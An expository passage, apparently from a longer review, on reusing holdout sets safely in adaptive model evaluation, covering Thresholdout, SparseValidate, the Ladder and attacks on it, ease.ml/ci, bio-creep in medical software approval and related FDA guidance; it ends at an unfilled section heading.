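Nissim, Stemmer and Tsfadia (2023), in *Adaptive Data Analysis in a Balanced Adversarial Model*, object that someone who already knows the population has little reason to query a sample of it. They split the adversary into one part that chooses the population and supplies the examples, and another, the analyst, that asks the questions without inside knowledge. The n² limit for efficient methods still holds, but it now requires public-key cryptography, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a private key can read it. Every example contains the same public key. The analyst learns it through ordinary questions,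 then encrypts the remaining questions without having the private keys. The limit still depends on a population with keys built into it and on questions that exploit them, but not on the analyst having information the gate lacks.

The data must also have many features. If only a few distinct examples are possible, a large enough holdout set closely resembles the whole population, and there is nothing to overfit. Hardt and Ullman consider the requirement mild and point to genetic studies with hundreds of patients and millions of positions in the genome. Image and text data easily meet it.

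The limit applies to gates that must answer every question accurately, or at least clearly more than half of them, so a method can also avoid it by giving less feedback. For example, Blum and Hardt's Ladder reports a new score only when a submission clearly beats the previous best.

### From the worst case to an ordinary search

The upper bounds hold for every search, so a team with enough data can rely on them without knowing how its candidates were produced, but few teams have that much data. For the 1,097 candidates at Meta and the larger evaluation set of 131,072 samples, the bound would be 5.4 points if the metric had been accuracy and the agents had seen only accept or reject, compared with 0.64 points for a fixed list. For the dashcam campaign, with 10,469 experiments and about 150 validation videos, the bound is wider than the entire scale. It therefore can't be used to show that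 the scores were accurate, but it isn't evidence that they were wrong.

The lower bounds prove that some searches overfit badly, but not how often developers run such searches by accident. Feldman and colleagues deliberately tried to overfit to ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark with 50,000 test images and 1,000 classes. Their best attack started from a good model's predictions and chose only between its top two classes for each image. With 5,000 queries, it inflated accuracy by about three percentage points. They suspect that a well-intentioned practitioner is unlikely to do this by accident, since it takes more sophistication than the attacks on two-class problems.

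Automation weakens that reassurance somewhat. A pipeline that trains many models, keeps those with the best holdout scores and averages their predictions follows the same steps as the coin-flip construction. That construction relies on independent guesses, so a pipeline whose models share many mistakes will overfit less.

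## The reusable holdout and the Ladder

Developers who cannot collect fresh examples for every candidate can limit what the gate reveals about the existing ones. Two methods from 2015 do this with proven accuracy guarantees. Thresholdout, by Dwork and colleagues, returns the training-set estimate when it is close to the holdout estimate, and otherwise returns the holdout estimate with added noise. The Ladder, by Blum and Hardt, releases a new score only if it is clearly better than the best one so far.

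### Thresholdout step by step

The developers have full access to the training set but can reach the holdout set only through the algorithm. They first choose a threshold T, a noise level σ and a budget B. For each classifier they submit, Thresholdout does the following:

1. It computes the classifier's average score on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. It compares the gap between the two scores with T plus some random noise.
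3. If the gap is smaller, it returns the training score, so the developers learn only that this score was about right.
4. If the gap is larger, it returns the holdout score plus noise, takes one unit from the budget and draws new noise for the threshold.
5. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

Suppose T is four percentage points. If a classifier scores 95% on the training set and 81% on the holdout set, the reusable holdout returns roughly 81% and uses up one unit. If the scores are 82% and 81%, it usually returns 82% without using up a unit.

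If a classifier scores 83% in training and 80% on the holdout set, Thresholdout can return 83% when T is larger than three percentage points, and the classifier passes a gate with a passing score of 82%. The developers therefore need a T smaller than the differences they care about, or a higher passing score.

Models that memorise their training data cause another problem. Their training scores are close to 100%, so nearly every submission uses up budget. Dwork and colleagues note that the guarantee holds for any source of the initial estimate, so a team could replace the training score with one from a second set of held-back examples. They also describe a one-sided version that uses budget only when the training score is too high.

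### Why noise protects the holdout set

The noise comes from *differential privacy*, a standard for publishing statistics about a group without revealing much about any one member. A randomised method has privacy level λ if replacing any single example changes the probability of every possible answer by a factor of at most e^λ.

With 2,000 holdout examples, replacing one changes a classifier's score by at most 0.05 percentage points. Suppose the gate adds noise to the score, drawn from a Laplace distribution (symmetric and sharply peaked), with an average size of one percentage point. Replacing one example then changes the probability of any answer by a factor of at most e^0.05, or about 5%. The developers still learn roughly how good the classifier is, because that depends on all 2,000 examples together, but they learn very little about any particular example. This limits overfitting, which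 happens when classifiers are fitted to the particular examples in the holdout set.

Dwork and colleagues turn this into a bound. If everything the developers learn about the holdout set has privacy level λ, the score of the classifier they build from it is off by more than λ with probability at most

6e^(−λ²n).

For λ = 0.05 and n = 2,000, this is 4%. The bound holds however the developers use the answers, because no further processing can make a private answer less private. It therefore applies equally to an engineer, an AI agent and an attacker.

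However, privacy levels add up across answers. Ten answers with one-point noise have a combined level of 0.5, at which the bound allows a 50-point error. To bring the total back to 0.05, the gate would need to add ten points of noise to each answer, which is too much to tell 80% from 82%. Under a finer analysis, the total grows only with the square root of the number of answers, but a small holdout set still supports only a few useful answers.

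*Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) had already used differential privacy to answer adaptive questions, and the practical version of its method adds noise to every answer. Thresholdout makes the holdout last longer, because only large gaps between the training and holdout scores use it up. When the gap is small, Thresholdout returns the training score, which reveals very little about the holdout because the noisy threshold hides how close the two scores were.

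### What the guarantee costs

Let k be the number of submissions (m in the paper's notation). With probability at least 1 − δ, every answer is within ε of the true score until B of the submitted classifiers have had training scores that were off by more than ε/2. The number of holdout examples this requires is of the order of

(ln(k/δ) / ε²) · min{B, √(B · ln(ln(k/δ)/ε))}.

The first factor is, up to a constant, the number of examples needed to evaluate a fixed list of k candidates. The second is how many times more examples are needed because of feedback, and it depends almost entirely on the budget. The number of submissions can therefore grow exponentially with n, and the budget can grow almost as fast as n². For large budgets, allowing four times as many overfitted submissions roughly doubles the number of examples needed.

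The constants in the proof are so large that 10,000 submissions, with a budget of 10, a one-point error and a 5% chance of failure, require about 2 billion examples. Giving each of the 10,000 candidates its own fresh set of 64,500 would take fewer, about 645 million. Dwork and colleagues did not intend the settings in their proof for direct use, and they chose smaller values of T and the noise for their experiment.

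### An experiment on data with nothing to find

The experiment imitates a common way of building a classifier, in which an analyst looks for attributes that correlate with the label and combines them. Dwork and colleagues generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 attributes drawn at random. The labels were also random, so every classifier had a true accuracy of 50%.

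The analyst keeps an attribute if its correlation with the label has the same sign in the training and holdout sets and is at least one standard deviation from zero in each. The classifier is a vote among the kept attributes with the strongest training correlations. With 500 attributes, it scored over 63% on both sets, varying by less than half a point across 100 runs, but it did no better than chance on fresh data. The check failed because the analyst used the same holdout examples to choose the attributes and to score the classifier. Cross-validation would not have helped, since it also uses the same data for both.

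The researchers then repeated the procedure with Thresholdout, setting T to four points and the noise to one point, and this prevented the overfitting. The reported accuracy was still off by up to four points, as expected when Thresholdout returns a training score within T of the holdout score.

A method that revealed nothing about the holdout set would also prevent overfitting, so the researchers ran a second experiment in which 20 of the attributes carried a weak signal. The highest achievable accuracy on these data was about 60.6%. The analyst using Thresholdout still found a good classifier without overfitting.

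These results are encouraging but do not test the theorem, because the settings were below what the proof requires and the noise was Gaussian instead of Laplace. Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee does not extend to Gaussian noise.

### Limiting the number of passes

A pass/fail gate can report only whether a model passed, without a score. The 2015 paper includes a second method, SparseValidate, that answers yes-or-no questions about the holdout set. Dwork and colleagues give the example of asking whether a classifier's accuracy is at least a chosen value, which is what a threshold gate checks. SparseValidate adds no noise. It limits the total number of questions and the number of "yes" answers, and stops answering once the developers reach either limit.

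This works because a history with few passes has a short description. If the gate allows k submissions but closes after B passes, the positions of those passes describe the whole history. The number of candidates the team could ever submit, over all possible histories, is then

C(k,1) + C(k,2) + … + C(k,B),

where C(k,j) is the number of ways to choose j items from k. For 10,000 submissions and at most 10 passes, this is about 2^111, compared with about 2^10,000 without a limit. The union bound then requires

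n = (ln 2^111 + ln(2/δ)) / (2ε²),

or about 400,000 examples for ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05. Other limits give the following requirements:

| Passes allowed in 10,000 submissions | Examples needed to keep every score within one point |
|---|---|
| 1 | 64,500 |
| 10 | 400,000 |
| 100 | 2.8 million |
| No limit | 35 million |

A gate that closes after the first candidate passes needs no more data than a gate that screens a fixed list of candidates. Every result before that pass is "fail", so the developers follow the same path through the tree up to that point, whatever the holdout set contains.

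A team may care more about rejecting clearly weak models than about precise scores. With a limit of 10 passes in 10,000 submissions, about 100,000 examples are enough for a 95% probability that no classifier with a true accuracy of 80% or less passes a threshold of 82%.

For the running gate with 2,000 examples, the same limit guarantees only that scores are within 14 points of the truth. False passes also use up the allowance. Classifiers with a true accuracy of 80% pass this gate 1.29% of the time, so screening about 775 of them would use up ten passes on average, even if nobody adapted to the results. A higher passing score would make the allowance last longer.

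The method also helps little when many candidates pass. The agents at Meta accepted 325 of 1,097 candidates. If the metric had been accuracy on the larger evaluation set, a limit of 325 passes would have lowered the bound only from 5.4 points to 5.0.

SparseValidate works for almost any yes-or-no question, including those whose answer could depend heavily on one example, for which Thresholdout's noise would give no protection. It does not provide a corrected score when a candidate is overfitted, so Dwork and colleagues suggest keeping a separate dataset to compute one.

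### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for machine-learning competitions, where teams submit repeatedly and a public leaderboard shows each team's best score. The organiser chooses a step size η. For each submission, the Ladder does the following:

1. It scores the submission on the holdout set.
2. If the score beats the team's previous best by more than η, it releases the score, rounded to the nearest multiple of η.
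3. Otherwise it shows the previous best again.

Suppose the step size is one point and the best score so far is 80%. A submission that scores 80.6% leaves the displayed best at 80%, while one that scores 81.2% raises it to 81%. An engineer who gains six correct answers out of 2,000 by luck therefore sees no improvement and has no reason to build on the last adjustment, but the engineer also sees no improvement when a gain of that size is real.

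The guarantee covers only the displayed best score, which stays close to the highest true score among the submissions so far. The developers may learn nothing about a submission that did not improve on the best score.

The proof counts histories again. Scores lie between 0 and 1, so the best score can rise by η at most about 1/η times, however many submissions the team makes. To describe the history, it is enough to list when each rise occurred and what score the Ladder released, which takes roughly (1/η)·log(k/η) bits. A small step makes the displayed score more precise, but it allows more rises and so more histories. With the best compromise, the error is of order

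(log(kn)/n)^(1/3).

The number of submissions appears only inside the logarithm, whereas the error of plain scores can grow with √k.

Blum and Hardt prove that no method can do better than an error of order √(log k/n). In the proof, they hide one candidate that is better by a small ε among k equally good ones. Any sufficiently accurate leaderboard would identify it, and that takes about ln k/ε² examples. Ignoring constants, with 10,000 submissions and a million examples, the Ladder's formula gives an error of about 2.8 percentage points and the lower bound gives about 0.3. The paper left open which is closer to the best achievable error.

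The proof also allows for a climb from 0% to 100%, which a real search seldom makes. A team that starts at 80% and agrees to stop at 85% can make only five one-point rises. By the same counting argument, about 225,000 examples would then keep the underlying scores of all 10,000 submissions within one point of the truth.

An organiser may not know what step size to choose, so Blum and Hardt also give a version that sets it automatically. It compares the new submission with the previous best on each example and computes the standard deviation s of the differences. It releases the new score if the improvement exceeds s/√n, one standard error of the difference.

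This paired comparison is useful because related classifiers make many of the same mistakes. If two classifiers give different results on only 100 of 2,000 examples, the required improvement is half a percentage point, or ten examples. If each is 80% accurate and their mistakes are independent, the required improvement is about 1.3 points. The rule corresponds to a significance level of about 15%. Blum and Hardt call it mainly heuristic, because it doesn't correct for repeated testing and the submissions may depend on the holdout set.

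### The Ladder on random labels and real submissions

The automatic version did well against the random-guess attack that defeats plain scores. Blum and Hardt tested it and Kaggle's scoring system on the same 4,000 leaderboard labels, and strengthened the attack by combining only guesses that had raised the best score. The Ladder's final score was no further from the truth than the best of the same number of random guesses would be, which is about 2.6 percentage points for 1,000 guesses. Each new record makes the next one less likely, so k guesses produce only about log k records, and a majority vote over so few gains little.

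The researchers also replayed 1,785 submissions from 200 teams in Kaggle's Photo Quality Prediction contest. Kaggle had used 3,600 examples for the public leaderboard and 8,400 for the private one that decided the final ranking. The Ladder barely changed either ranking. Among the top ten, two submissions swapped places on the private leaderboard and three changed order on the public one. None of these differences was statistically significant.

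This replay is evidence that the Ladder does little damage to a leaderboard with little overfitting. It cannot show that the Ladder prevents overfitting in practice, because the contest had hardly any. The top submissions did slightly worse on the public examples than on the private ones. The entrants had also responded to Kaggle's detailed scores, and might have submitted different models if they had received the Ladder's feedback instead.

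### One search with several accounts

The Ladder keeps a separate best score for each account, and a new account starts with none. Zheng (2015), in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard*, showed how much this matters. If one participant controls M accounts, the error bound becomes

(M · log k / n)^(1/3).

The number of accounts is outside the logarithm. A participant who opens a new account for every submission learns as much as from an ordinary leaderboard. With 1,000 accounts and 1,000 holdout examples, the random-guess attack raises a score from 50% to about 80%.

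Even a leaderboard that shows only exact ranks is unsafe. In Zheng's attack, the attacker submits a list of guesses from one account, then uses a second account to submit the same list with one prediction flipped. The ranks show which list is better, so the attacker can correct the predictions one at a time, just as with exact scores.

Zheng also found a weakness in the automatic Ladder that an attacker can exploit with only one account. The attacker starts with a list that is half ones and half zeros, then swaps a single one with a single zero. If both changes are correct, the score rises by 2/n. Because the two lists differ on only two examples, the Ladder requires an improvement of only √2/n, so it releases the new score. With 2,000 examples, a gain of 0.1 points is enough. The paired comparison that makes the rule sensitive to real improvements also helps an attacker who makes very small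 changes. A fixed step size avoids this problem, and Zheng showed that rounding the best score to multiples of η is enough without a separate margin.

An automated pipeline can have several accounts in this sense without anyone intending it. If each agent or branch of a search keeps its own best score and the agents share what they learn, they receive more information together than one Ladder would have released. Resetting the baseline for each new project on the same holdout set has a similar effect. Blum and Hardt describe a version that keeps one Ladder for each rank on the leaderboard instead of one for each team, so its protection does not depend on who submits. A company could use one Ladder for the whole pipeline, but a lucky score would then raise the threshold for every branch, and a better model would have to beat that score by a full step.

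### How much data the methods need in practice

The proofs show that the following numbers of examples are enough for 10,000 submissions, a one-point error and a 5% chance of failure. A real search might need far fewer.

| Method | What the developers learn | What limits its use | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed list | Nothing until all candidates are in | Candidates cannot respond to results | 64,500 |
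| Pass/fail, at most 10 passes | One bit per submission | The number of passes | 400,000 |
| Ladder, one account | The best score so far, rounded | Small improvements stay hidden | 29 million |
| Thresholdout, budget of 10 | The training score or a noisy holdout score | The number of overfitted submissions | 2 billion |

The Ladder guarantees the accuracy of only the best score, whereas Thresholdout gives an accurate answer for every submission until its budget runs out. The Ladder's figure comes from Zheng's version of the bound and would rise to about 200 million with seven accounts. The Ladder's advantage appears in longer searches. For a million submissions, it needs 42 million examples, compared with 3.5 billion for unlimited pass/fail feedback.

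All these guarantees assume that the holdout examples are independent draws from the population and that the developers have no other source of information about them. A log showing which examples each model got wrong would defeat any of these methods.

Zheng estimates that the Ladder needs about a million examples to keep its error to one percentage point, ignoring constants and logarithms, and considers even that impossible for most competitions. An organiser with that much data might do better to give it to entrants for training. Zheng adds that nobody had found an attack that causes an error as large as the cube-root bound, so the Ladder may work better than the bound implies.

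In *Guaranteed Validity for Empirical Approaches to Adaptive Data Analysis* (2019), Rogers, Srebro and colleagues compared the proven bounds for noise-based methods with the simplest alternative, splitting the holdout set into equal parts and using each part once. Noise-based methods should do better as the number of questions grows, because the number of examples needed for splitting grows in proportion to it. Yet the proven bounds are better than splitting only when both the dataset and the number of questions are large, which Rogers and colleagues call a major obstacle to practical adoption. They tightened the bounds, and *A New Analysis of Differential Privacy's Generalization Guarantees* (2019) tightened them again, but large datasets were still necessary.

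The two sources of waste are loose proofs and the assumption of a worst-case analyst. To see which mattered more, Rogers and colleagues attacked the methods, using 5,000 examples and up to 50,000 questions. When the gate added Gaussian noise to every answer, the error they produced was within a factor of 2.5 of the proven limit. For Thresholdout, the gap between the error and the limit was large and grew with the number of questions, so either its proof is very loose or nobody has found the best attack.

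Their own method, Guess and Check, avoids relying on these proofs. It splits the data in two and works as follows:

1. Any method, including Thresholdout, uses one part to guess an answer and an error margin.
2. Guess and Check compares the guess with the answer on the other part, which serves as the holdout set.
3. If the two are close enough to support the claimed margin, it releases the guess.
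4. If they are not, it returns a rounded holdout answer and applies a stricter check to later guesses.

A successful check reveals little, so, as with SparseValidate, the total information revealed depends mainly on the number of failures. The final guarantee holds even if nobody can prove anything about the method that makes the guesses.

Rogers and colleagues tested this with up to 40,000 questions. Guess and Check answered roughly a hundred times as many questions as the best bounds for Gaussian noise allowed. It also beat splitting the data when there were about 2,000 examples or more. In one run with 30,000 examples, four of the 40,000 checks failed, and the certified margin was nearly always within a factor of two of the actual error. With more than 5,000 examples, Thresholdout answered all 40,000 questions with errors below ten points, although its proof gave no useful guarantee at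 that size.

These results suggest that many searches need smaller samples than the proofs require. But the test was less demanding than a determined search, because only about 200 of the 40,000 questions were difficult adaptive ones. An error of ten percentage points would be far too large for a gate that has to distinguish a model scoring 80% from one scoring 82%.

### Medical devices and other uses

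In *The reusable holdout*, a blog post on the two methods, Hardt (2015) suggested using the Ladder for a company benchmark that engineers use repeatedly to test improvements before deployment. Such a benchmark is similar to the gates in automated pipelines. Documented interest since then has come mostly from research, and the most developed example concerns medical software.

Manufacturers of AI-based medical devices want to update their models after approval, but labelled medical data are scarce. Alexej Gossmann, a researcher at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), told Diagnostics World News (2019) that each evaluation must be "independent from all data the algorithm has ever seen before". Gossmann and colleagues adapted Thresholdout to AUC, a ranking measure common in medical testing.

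DIDSR's *ThresholdoutAUC* code trains five types of classifier through 30 rounds of changes, choosing the best model in each round by its score on one fixed test set. The researchers ran this simulation 100 times and also tried the method on detecting bleeding in head CT scans. Ordinary reuse of the test set substantially inflated the measured AUC, according to FDA's *Performance Evaluation Methods for Evolving Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices*. Thresholdout reduced the bias but made the reported scores less certain.

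Again, the method was easier to use than its theoretical guarantee. Rogers and colleagues note that the formal bounds in a 2018 paper by Gossmann and colleagues required "unrealistically large" datasets.

The FDA presents this work as research and does not require manufacturers to use Thresholdout. Its guidance on reused test data, which the consultancy Innolitics quotes in *How to Avoid $100k AI/ML Mistake*, relies on organisational controls instead. Under this guidance, manufacturers who want the agency to consider reused data should restrict staff access to results for individual cases and subgroups. They may also need a "firewall" between the people who assess the device and those who develop the algorithm. These controls block the most informative kind of feedback, but they do not determine how many times a manufacturer can safely reuse the data, as a budget or a limit on passes would.

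## Simulated approval gates for a stream of model updates

Even when access to the results is restricted, a gate needs rules for deciding when to pass a model and when its holdout set is used up. Several research groups have written complete rules for both and tested them on streams of updates. Most of these studies are simulations in which the researchers know each model's true quality, so they can count the bad approvals.

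### Test conditions and feedback in ease.ml/ci

Renggli and colleagues modelled their gate, ease.ml/ci, on continuous integration, the software practice of testing every change automatically before it joins the shared code. Their conditions use three quantities: the new model's accuracy, the old model's accuracy, and the share of predictions that differ between the two. One example requires the new model to be at least two points more accurate than the old one, with an error tolerance of one point. The new model passes if its measured gain is above three points and fails if the gain is below one point. Between those limits, the team cannot tell from the data whether the true gain reaches two points, so it decides beforehand whether to reject all such models, which prevents false passes, or accept them all, which prevents false rejections.

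The team also chooses how much the developers learn. The table gives the number of labels the basic version of the system needs for 32 submissions, about one a day for a month, with a one-point tolerance and a reliability of 0.9999.

| Feedback setting | What the developers learn | Labels to check one accuracy | Labels to compare new with old |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 63,000 | 267,000 |
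| First change | Each failure and the first pass, after which the team replaces the set | 63,000 per set | 267,000 per set |
| Full | Pass or fail after every submission | 157,000 | 642,000 |

Full feedback requires more labels because the union bound must cover all 2^32 possible histories. Comparing two models takes about four times as many labels as checking one, because the basic version estimates each accuracy separately and allows an error of half a point in each. At a tolerance of 2.5 points, checking one accuracy takes only about 10,000 labels without feedback and 25,000 with it.

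### Replacing the holdout set after a pass

The "first change" setting gives developers feedback but needs only as many test examples as a fixed list of candidates would. As with a gate that closes after its first pass, every answer before the pass is "fail", so the candidates do not depend on which examples the set contains. A pass reveals something about the examples, but the next candidate is tested on new ones. The team can then give the old set to the developers to use in building models.

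The number of labels needed depends on how often models pass. For 32 submissions, two sets of 63,000 labels use fewer labels than one set of 157,000, but three sets use more. Replacing the set therefore saves labels only if at most one model passes before the final submission. Renggli and colleagues recommend replacement for conditions that models rarely meet, such as a gain of ten points.

Replacing the test set becomes more favourable in longer searches. For 10,000 submissions, the earlier calculation gave 35 million examples for unlimited pass/fail feedback and 64,500 for a fixed list, so a team could replace the smaller set more than 500 times before using as many examples as the single large set. But replacement can still require more examples if candidates pass often. The agents at Meta accepted 325 of 1,097 candidates and would have needed a new set every three or four submissions.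 If the metric had been accuracy, with a one-point tolerance and a 5% chance of failure, those sets would have required about 17 million examples, compared with 3.8 million for a single set large enough for full feedback.

The sister system in *Quantitative Overfitting Management for Human-in-the-loop ML Application Development with ease.ml/meter* (Hubis, Wu and Zhang, 2019) warns developers about overfitting instead of passing or failing their models. Developers can study one labelled set freely, while a second is encrypted to keep it hidden from them. For each new model, the system uses one of five signals to show how far apart the model's scores on the two sets are. It also gives an upper bound on how far the model's score on the hidden set may be from its true score. When the system can no longer guarantee that bound, it requests a new hidden set.

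### Fewer labels when few predictions change

A new version of a deployed model usually makes most of the same predictions as the old one. Examples on which the two agree contribute nothing to the difference in accuracy, so they add no noise to it either. If the models differ on at most a share p of examples, Renggli and colleagues show that a list of k submissions without feedback needs

n = ln(4k/δ) / (p · h(ε/p)), where h(u) = (1 + u) ln(1 + u) − u.

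For p = 0.1 and the same tolerance and reliability as before, 32 submissions require 29,000 labels without feedback and 67,000 with it. Both figures are about a ninth of the basic ones for comparing two models. If the team replaces the set after each pass, the required size grows slowly with the number of submissions, reaching about 41,000 examples per set for 10,000 submissions.

Checking that two models differ on at most 10% of examples requires no labels, only their predictions. The team can then label just the examples on which the models disagree. Renggli and colleagues estimate that this takes 2,188 labels per submission, or about three hours' work at five seconds a label, but their estimate leaves out the allowance for repeated submissions. With full feedback over 32 submissions, the first comparison could need labels for a tenth of the 67,000 examples, or nearly 7,000. Later comparisons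 could reuse some of those labels.

The researchers tested the system on eight models that a team had entered in sequence in SemEval-2019, a language-processing competition. The task was to classify the emotion in a message as happy, sad, angry or other. The organisers later published 5,509 test items. For seven successive comparisons, each requiring a two-point gain, the basic method would have needed 44,268 labels without feedback. Because no two of the models differed on more than 10% of predictions, the 5,509 items were enough for a two-point tolerance at 0.998 reliability, or 2.2 points with full feedback. Every version of the condition left the seventh model active. The developers would presumably have preferred the eighth, but the choice matched the trend in test accuracy.

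This trial shows that such a gate can run on a few thousand labels. It did not test whether the gate protects against overfitting, because the developers received no test results while they built the models and the researchers had no second test set for checking the decisions. Renggli, Rimanic and colleagues (2021) name two further limitations in *A Data Quality-Driven View of MLOps*. The calculation assumes that the developer is deliberately trying to overfit, so it requires more labels than other developers need, and the system cannot handle a population that changes over time.

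### How a series of small losses gets through

A gate can also let quality decline even when its measurements are accurate. Drug regulators know this problem from non-inferiority trials, in which a new drug can pass if it is worse than an existing one by no more than a set margin. If each approved drug becomes the comparison for the next, these small losses can add up, which statisticians call *bio-creep*.

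Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019) studied bio-creep in medical software in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*. The FDA had just proposed letting manufacturers agree on an update procedure in advance and then release new versions without a fresh review each time. The researchers expected bio-creep to be a greater danger for software than for drugs because software is much easier to change.

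The simulated gate compared models on sensitivity (the share of patients with the condition that a model detects) and specificity (the share of patients without it that a model clears). An update was acceptable if it was better on at least one measure and no more than five percentage points worse on the other. A series of acceptable updates can still make a model worse on both measures. Suppose one update loses 2.5 points of sensitivity and gains 1.25 points of specificity, and the next does the reverse. Each is acceptable compared with its predecessor, but together they lower both measures by 1.25 points, and repeating them would lower both further.

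Bio-creep therefore differs from chance selection and adaptive overfitting. Even an infinitely large test set would not prevent it, because it arises when the gate compares each new model with the last approved version and permits a small drop. A gate that requires 82% accuracy from every model avoids this problem.

### Error budgets for approvals

The 2019 paper compares six policies. One keeps the original model, another approves every update, and a third tests each update against the original at the usual 5% error level. A fourth tests each update at the same level against the latest approved version. The other two control how often bad approvals happen, meaning approvals of a model that is unacceptable compared with any earlier approved version.

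One of these policies limits the expected number of bad approvals within a window of 15 time points to 0.2. It treats this limit as a budget. Each new update uses some of the budget for its tests, and that amount becomes available again once those tests have left the window. Spread evenly over 15 updates, the budget allows each about a 1.3% chance of a bad approval. If the window never ended, the policy would never recover any of its budget, and eventually it could approve almost nothing.

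A candidate must beat every approved version, in order from oldest to newest, and testing stops at the first failure. The extra comparisons use none of the error budget, because a candidate can be wrongly approved only if it gets past the first version against which it is truly unacceptable, and that test's error level already limits the chance of this.

The remaining policy rewards progress by increasing the budget with each new "benchmark", an approved model that has proved superior to the previous benchmark. It divides the number of bad approvals by one plus the number of new benchmarks. Feng and colleagues count benchmarks instead of approvals because a manufacturer could inflate the number of approvals by alternating between two nearly equal models.

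The researchers ran each simulation 50 times. In one, the updates followed the declining pattern described above for 200 time points. In another, which lasted 100 time points, the updates improved for the first 15 and then alternately declined and improved. The table shows the average sensitivity of the model in use at the end.

| Policy | Declining updates | Mixed updates |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the original | 78.8% | 69.7% |
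| Approve everything | Became useless | 71.1% |
| Test against the original | 77.9% | 74.9% |
| Test against the latest approved | 71.5% | 80.1% |
| Budget for the number of bad approvals | 77.8% | 79.9% |
| Budget that grows with benchmarks | 77.7% | 79.9% |

Testing against the latest version allowed bio-creep in the first stream but did best in the second. Testing against the original had the opposite result, because once the models had improved, it accepted almost any decline that stayed above the weak starting point. Only the two budget policies did well in both streams. Neither made a bad approval, though 50 clean runs are still compatible with a true rate of one bad run in 17.

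The two budget policies delayed good updates. When developers retrained a model on a growing dataset, every policy that allowed updates ended at about 95% sensitivity, but average sensitivity over the 40 time points was 82.5% under the budget policies and 92.2% when the gate approved everything. Feng and colleagues conclude that the budget policies cannot control errors indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating. One option they suggest is for experts to review the device thoroughly every couple of years, with an automatic policy in between.

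All these policies tested models on newly collected patient data, with at least 200 cases per time point in most simulations, so the results provide little evidence about reusing one holdout set. The guarantees also rely on a stable population. In a simulation where the ranking of models changed over time, the policy that limits the number of bad approvals ended with a sensitivity of 63.3%, while keeping the original model would have given 77.3%.

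*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) addresses that weakness. Its method weights many approval strategies, from cautious to optimistic, and shifts weight towards those that have worked on recent data. The deployed model can also abstain from predicting, for a fixed penalty. If the population changes only gradually, the average loss stays below that penalty plus a small margin, however poor the proposed updates are.

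### Fifty updates on one reused test set

In *Sequential algorithmic modification with test data reuse* (2022), Feng, Pennello and colleagues use a setup closer to a fixed gate. They test every update on the same cases and tell the developer only whether it passed. They aim to keep the family-wise error rate for the whole series at or below 10%.

One simulation shows what happens without a correction. Each patient had 100 recorded variables, six of which affected the outcome. The starting model was already the best possible, so every change made it worse. The developer altered the weight of one irrelevant variable at a time. After an approval, the developer pushed that weight further in the same direction until a test failed. The developer tried 50 modifications on 100 test cases, and the gate tested each modification at the 10% level, as if it were the only one.

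This gate approved at least one inferior model in 75% of 400 runs. The researchers measured quality by AUC, or how well a model ranks patients with the condition above those without it. By the end, the gate's approvals implied that AUC had risen by at least 0.02, when it had actually fallen by 0.025 on average. All the corrected procedures kept the error rate at or below 10%.

The simulation does not separate the effect of feedback from the effect of making 50 attempts, because it included no comparison in which all 50 modifications were fixed beforehand. Some of the 75% would have occurred with a fixed list too. The developer used feedback only to decide how far to push a change that had passed.

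The standard correction, named after the mathematician Carlo Bonferroni, divides the permitted error equally among all the tests that might take place. With feedback, that means every candidate in the tree. Fifteen submissions have 32,767 possible candidates, so each receives an error level of about 0.000003, and a good model needs a measured gain of about 4.5 standard errors to pass. Feng and colleagues improve on this in three steps:

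- They recycle the budget. When a model passes, its share of the permitted error goes to the tests that follow. This is safe because if the approval was correct, it used up none of the permitted error, and if it was wrong, the series has already failed.
- They take account of similarity. A candidate that closely resembles one that has just failed is unlikely to pass by luck, so its test can be less strict.
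- They ask the developer to write down an exact updating plan in advance. The gate scores the planned models but never approves them or reveals their results. The more the real candidates resemble the planned ones, the smaller the correction they need.

The error guarantee holds even if the developer ignores the plan. Only the ability to recognise good updates suffers.

A second simulation used 800 test cases and 15 tests. This time the developer kept retraining on new data, and most updates were real improvements. The standard correction approved two updates on average. The average rose to 4.5 with recycling, to 5 when similarity was added, and to 5.5 with the written plan. Most of the gain in approvals came from recycling, the simplest of the changes. The final model's AUC was 0.80 with the plan and 0.75 under the standard correction.

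The researchers also tried the procedures on intensive-care records. The model predicted, 30 minutes ahead, whether a patient's blood pressure would fall dangerously low. They trained the first version on 40 admissions, added one admission at a time, and used 500 others to test 15 updates. To pass, an update had to raise AUC and keep its average predicted risk within five percentage points of the actual rate. Over 40 runs the procedures ranked in the same order as before, but the differences were smaller because the models improved quickly at first and then more slowly. The records were from real patients, but a program that retrained one kind of model still stood in for the developer.

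### What the FDA recommends

Four of the six researchers behind the 2022 paper worked at the FDA, but the agency's guidance does not prescribe their method. The FDA's *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data* (2022) covers software that marks possible abnormalities in medical images. In it, the FDA discourages repeated use of test data and encourages manufacturers to collect new cases. A manufacturer that still wants to reuse data should show that this does not bias the results unreasonably. Besides the firewall between assessors and developers, the agency recommends these controls:

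- draw the test cases at random from a larger database that grows over time
- retire cases from outdated imaging methods
- set a small, fixed limit on how often each case can be used
- keep a log of every access, with the test conditions and summary results

The FDA does not give a number for the limit. The limit applies to each case, so a manufacturer can replace the test set gradually. In companion guidance on studies with human readers, the FDA also recommends new readers for each study, since readers can become tuned to familiar cases, as software can.

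Manufacturers that reuse data should also report results separately for the reused cases and the new ones. Comparing the two is a direct check for overfitting, since a model tuned to the old cases should do worse on the new ones. The comparison detects only large effects unless there are many cases. If a test set has 1,000 old and 1,000 new cases and the model is 80% accurate, the difference between the two scores has a standard error of 1.8 percentage points.

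The proposal that prompted the work on bio-creep has since become formal but non-binding guidance. Under the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), a manufacturer describes the updates it intends to make, how it will develop and validate them, and their risks. Once the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can release those updates without a new submission for each. Yoo (2025), in *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP*, reports that the agency reissued the final guidance in August 2025. The law firm King & Spalding notes that the 2024 version also sets expectations for keeping test data independent of training and tuning data.

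### From tens of updates to thousands

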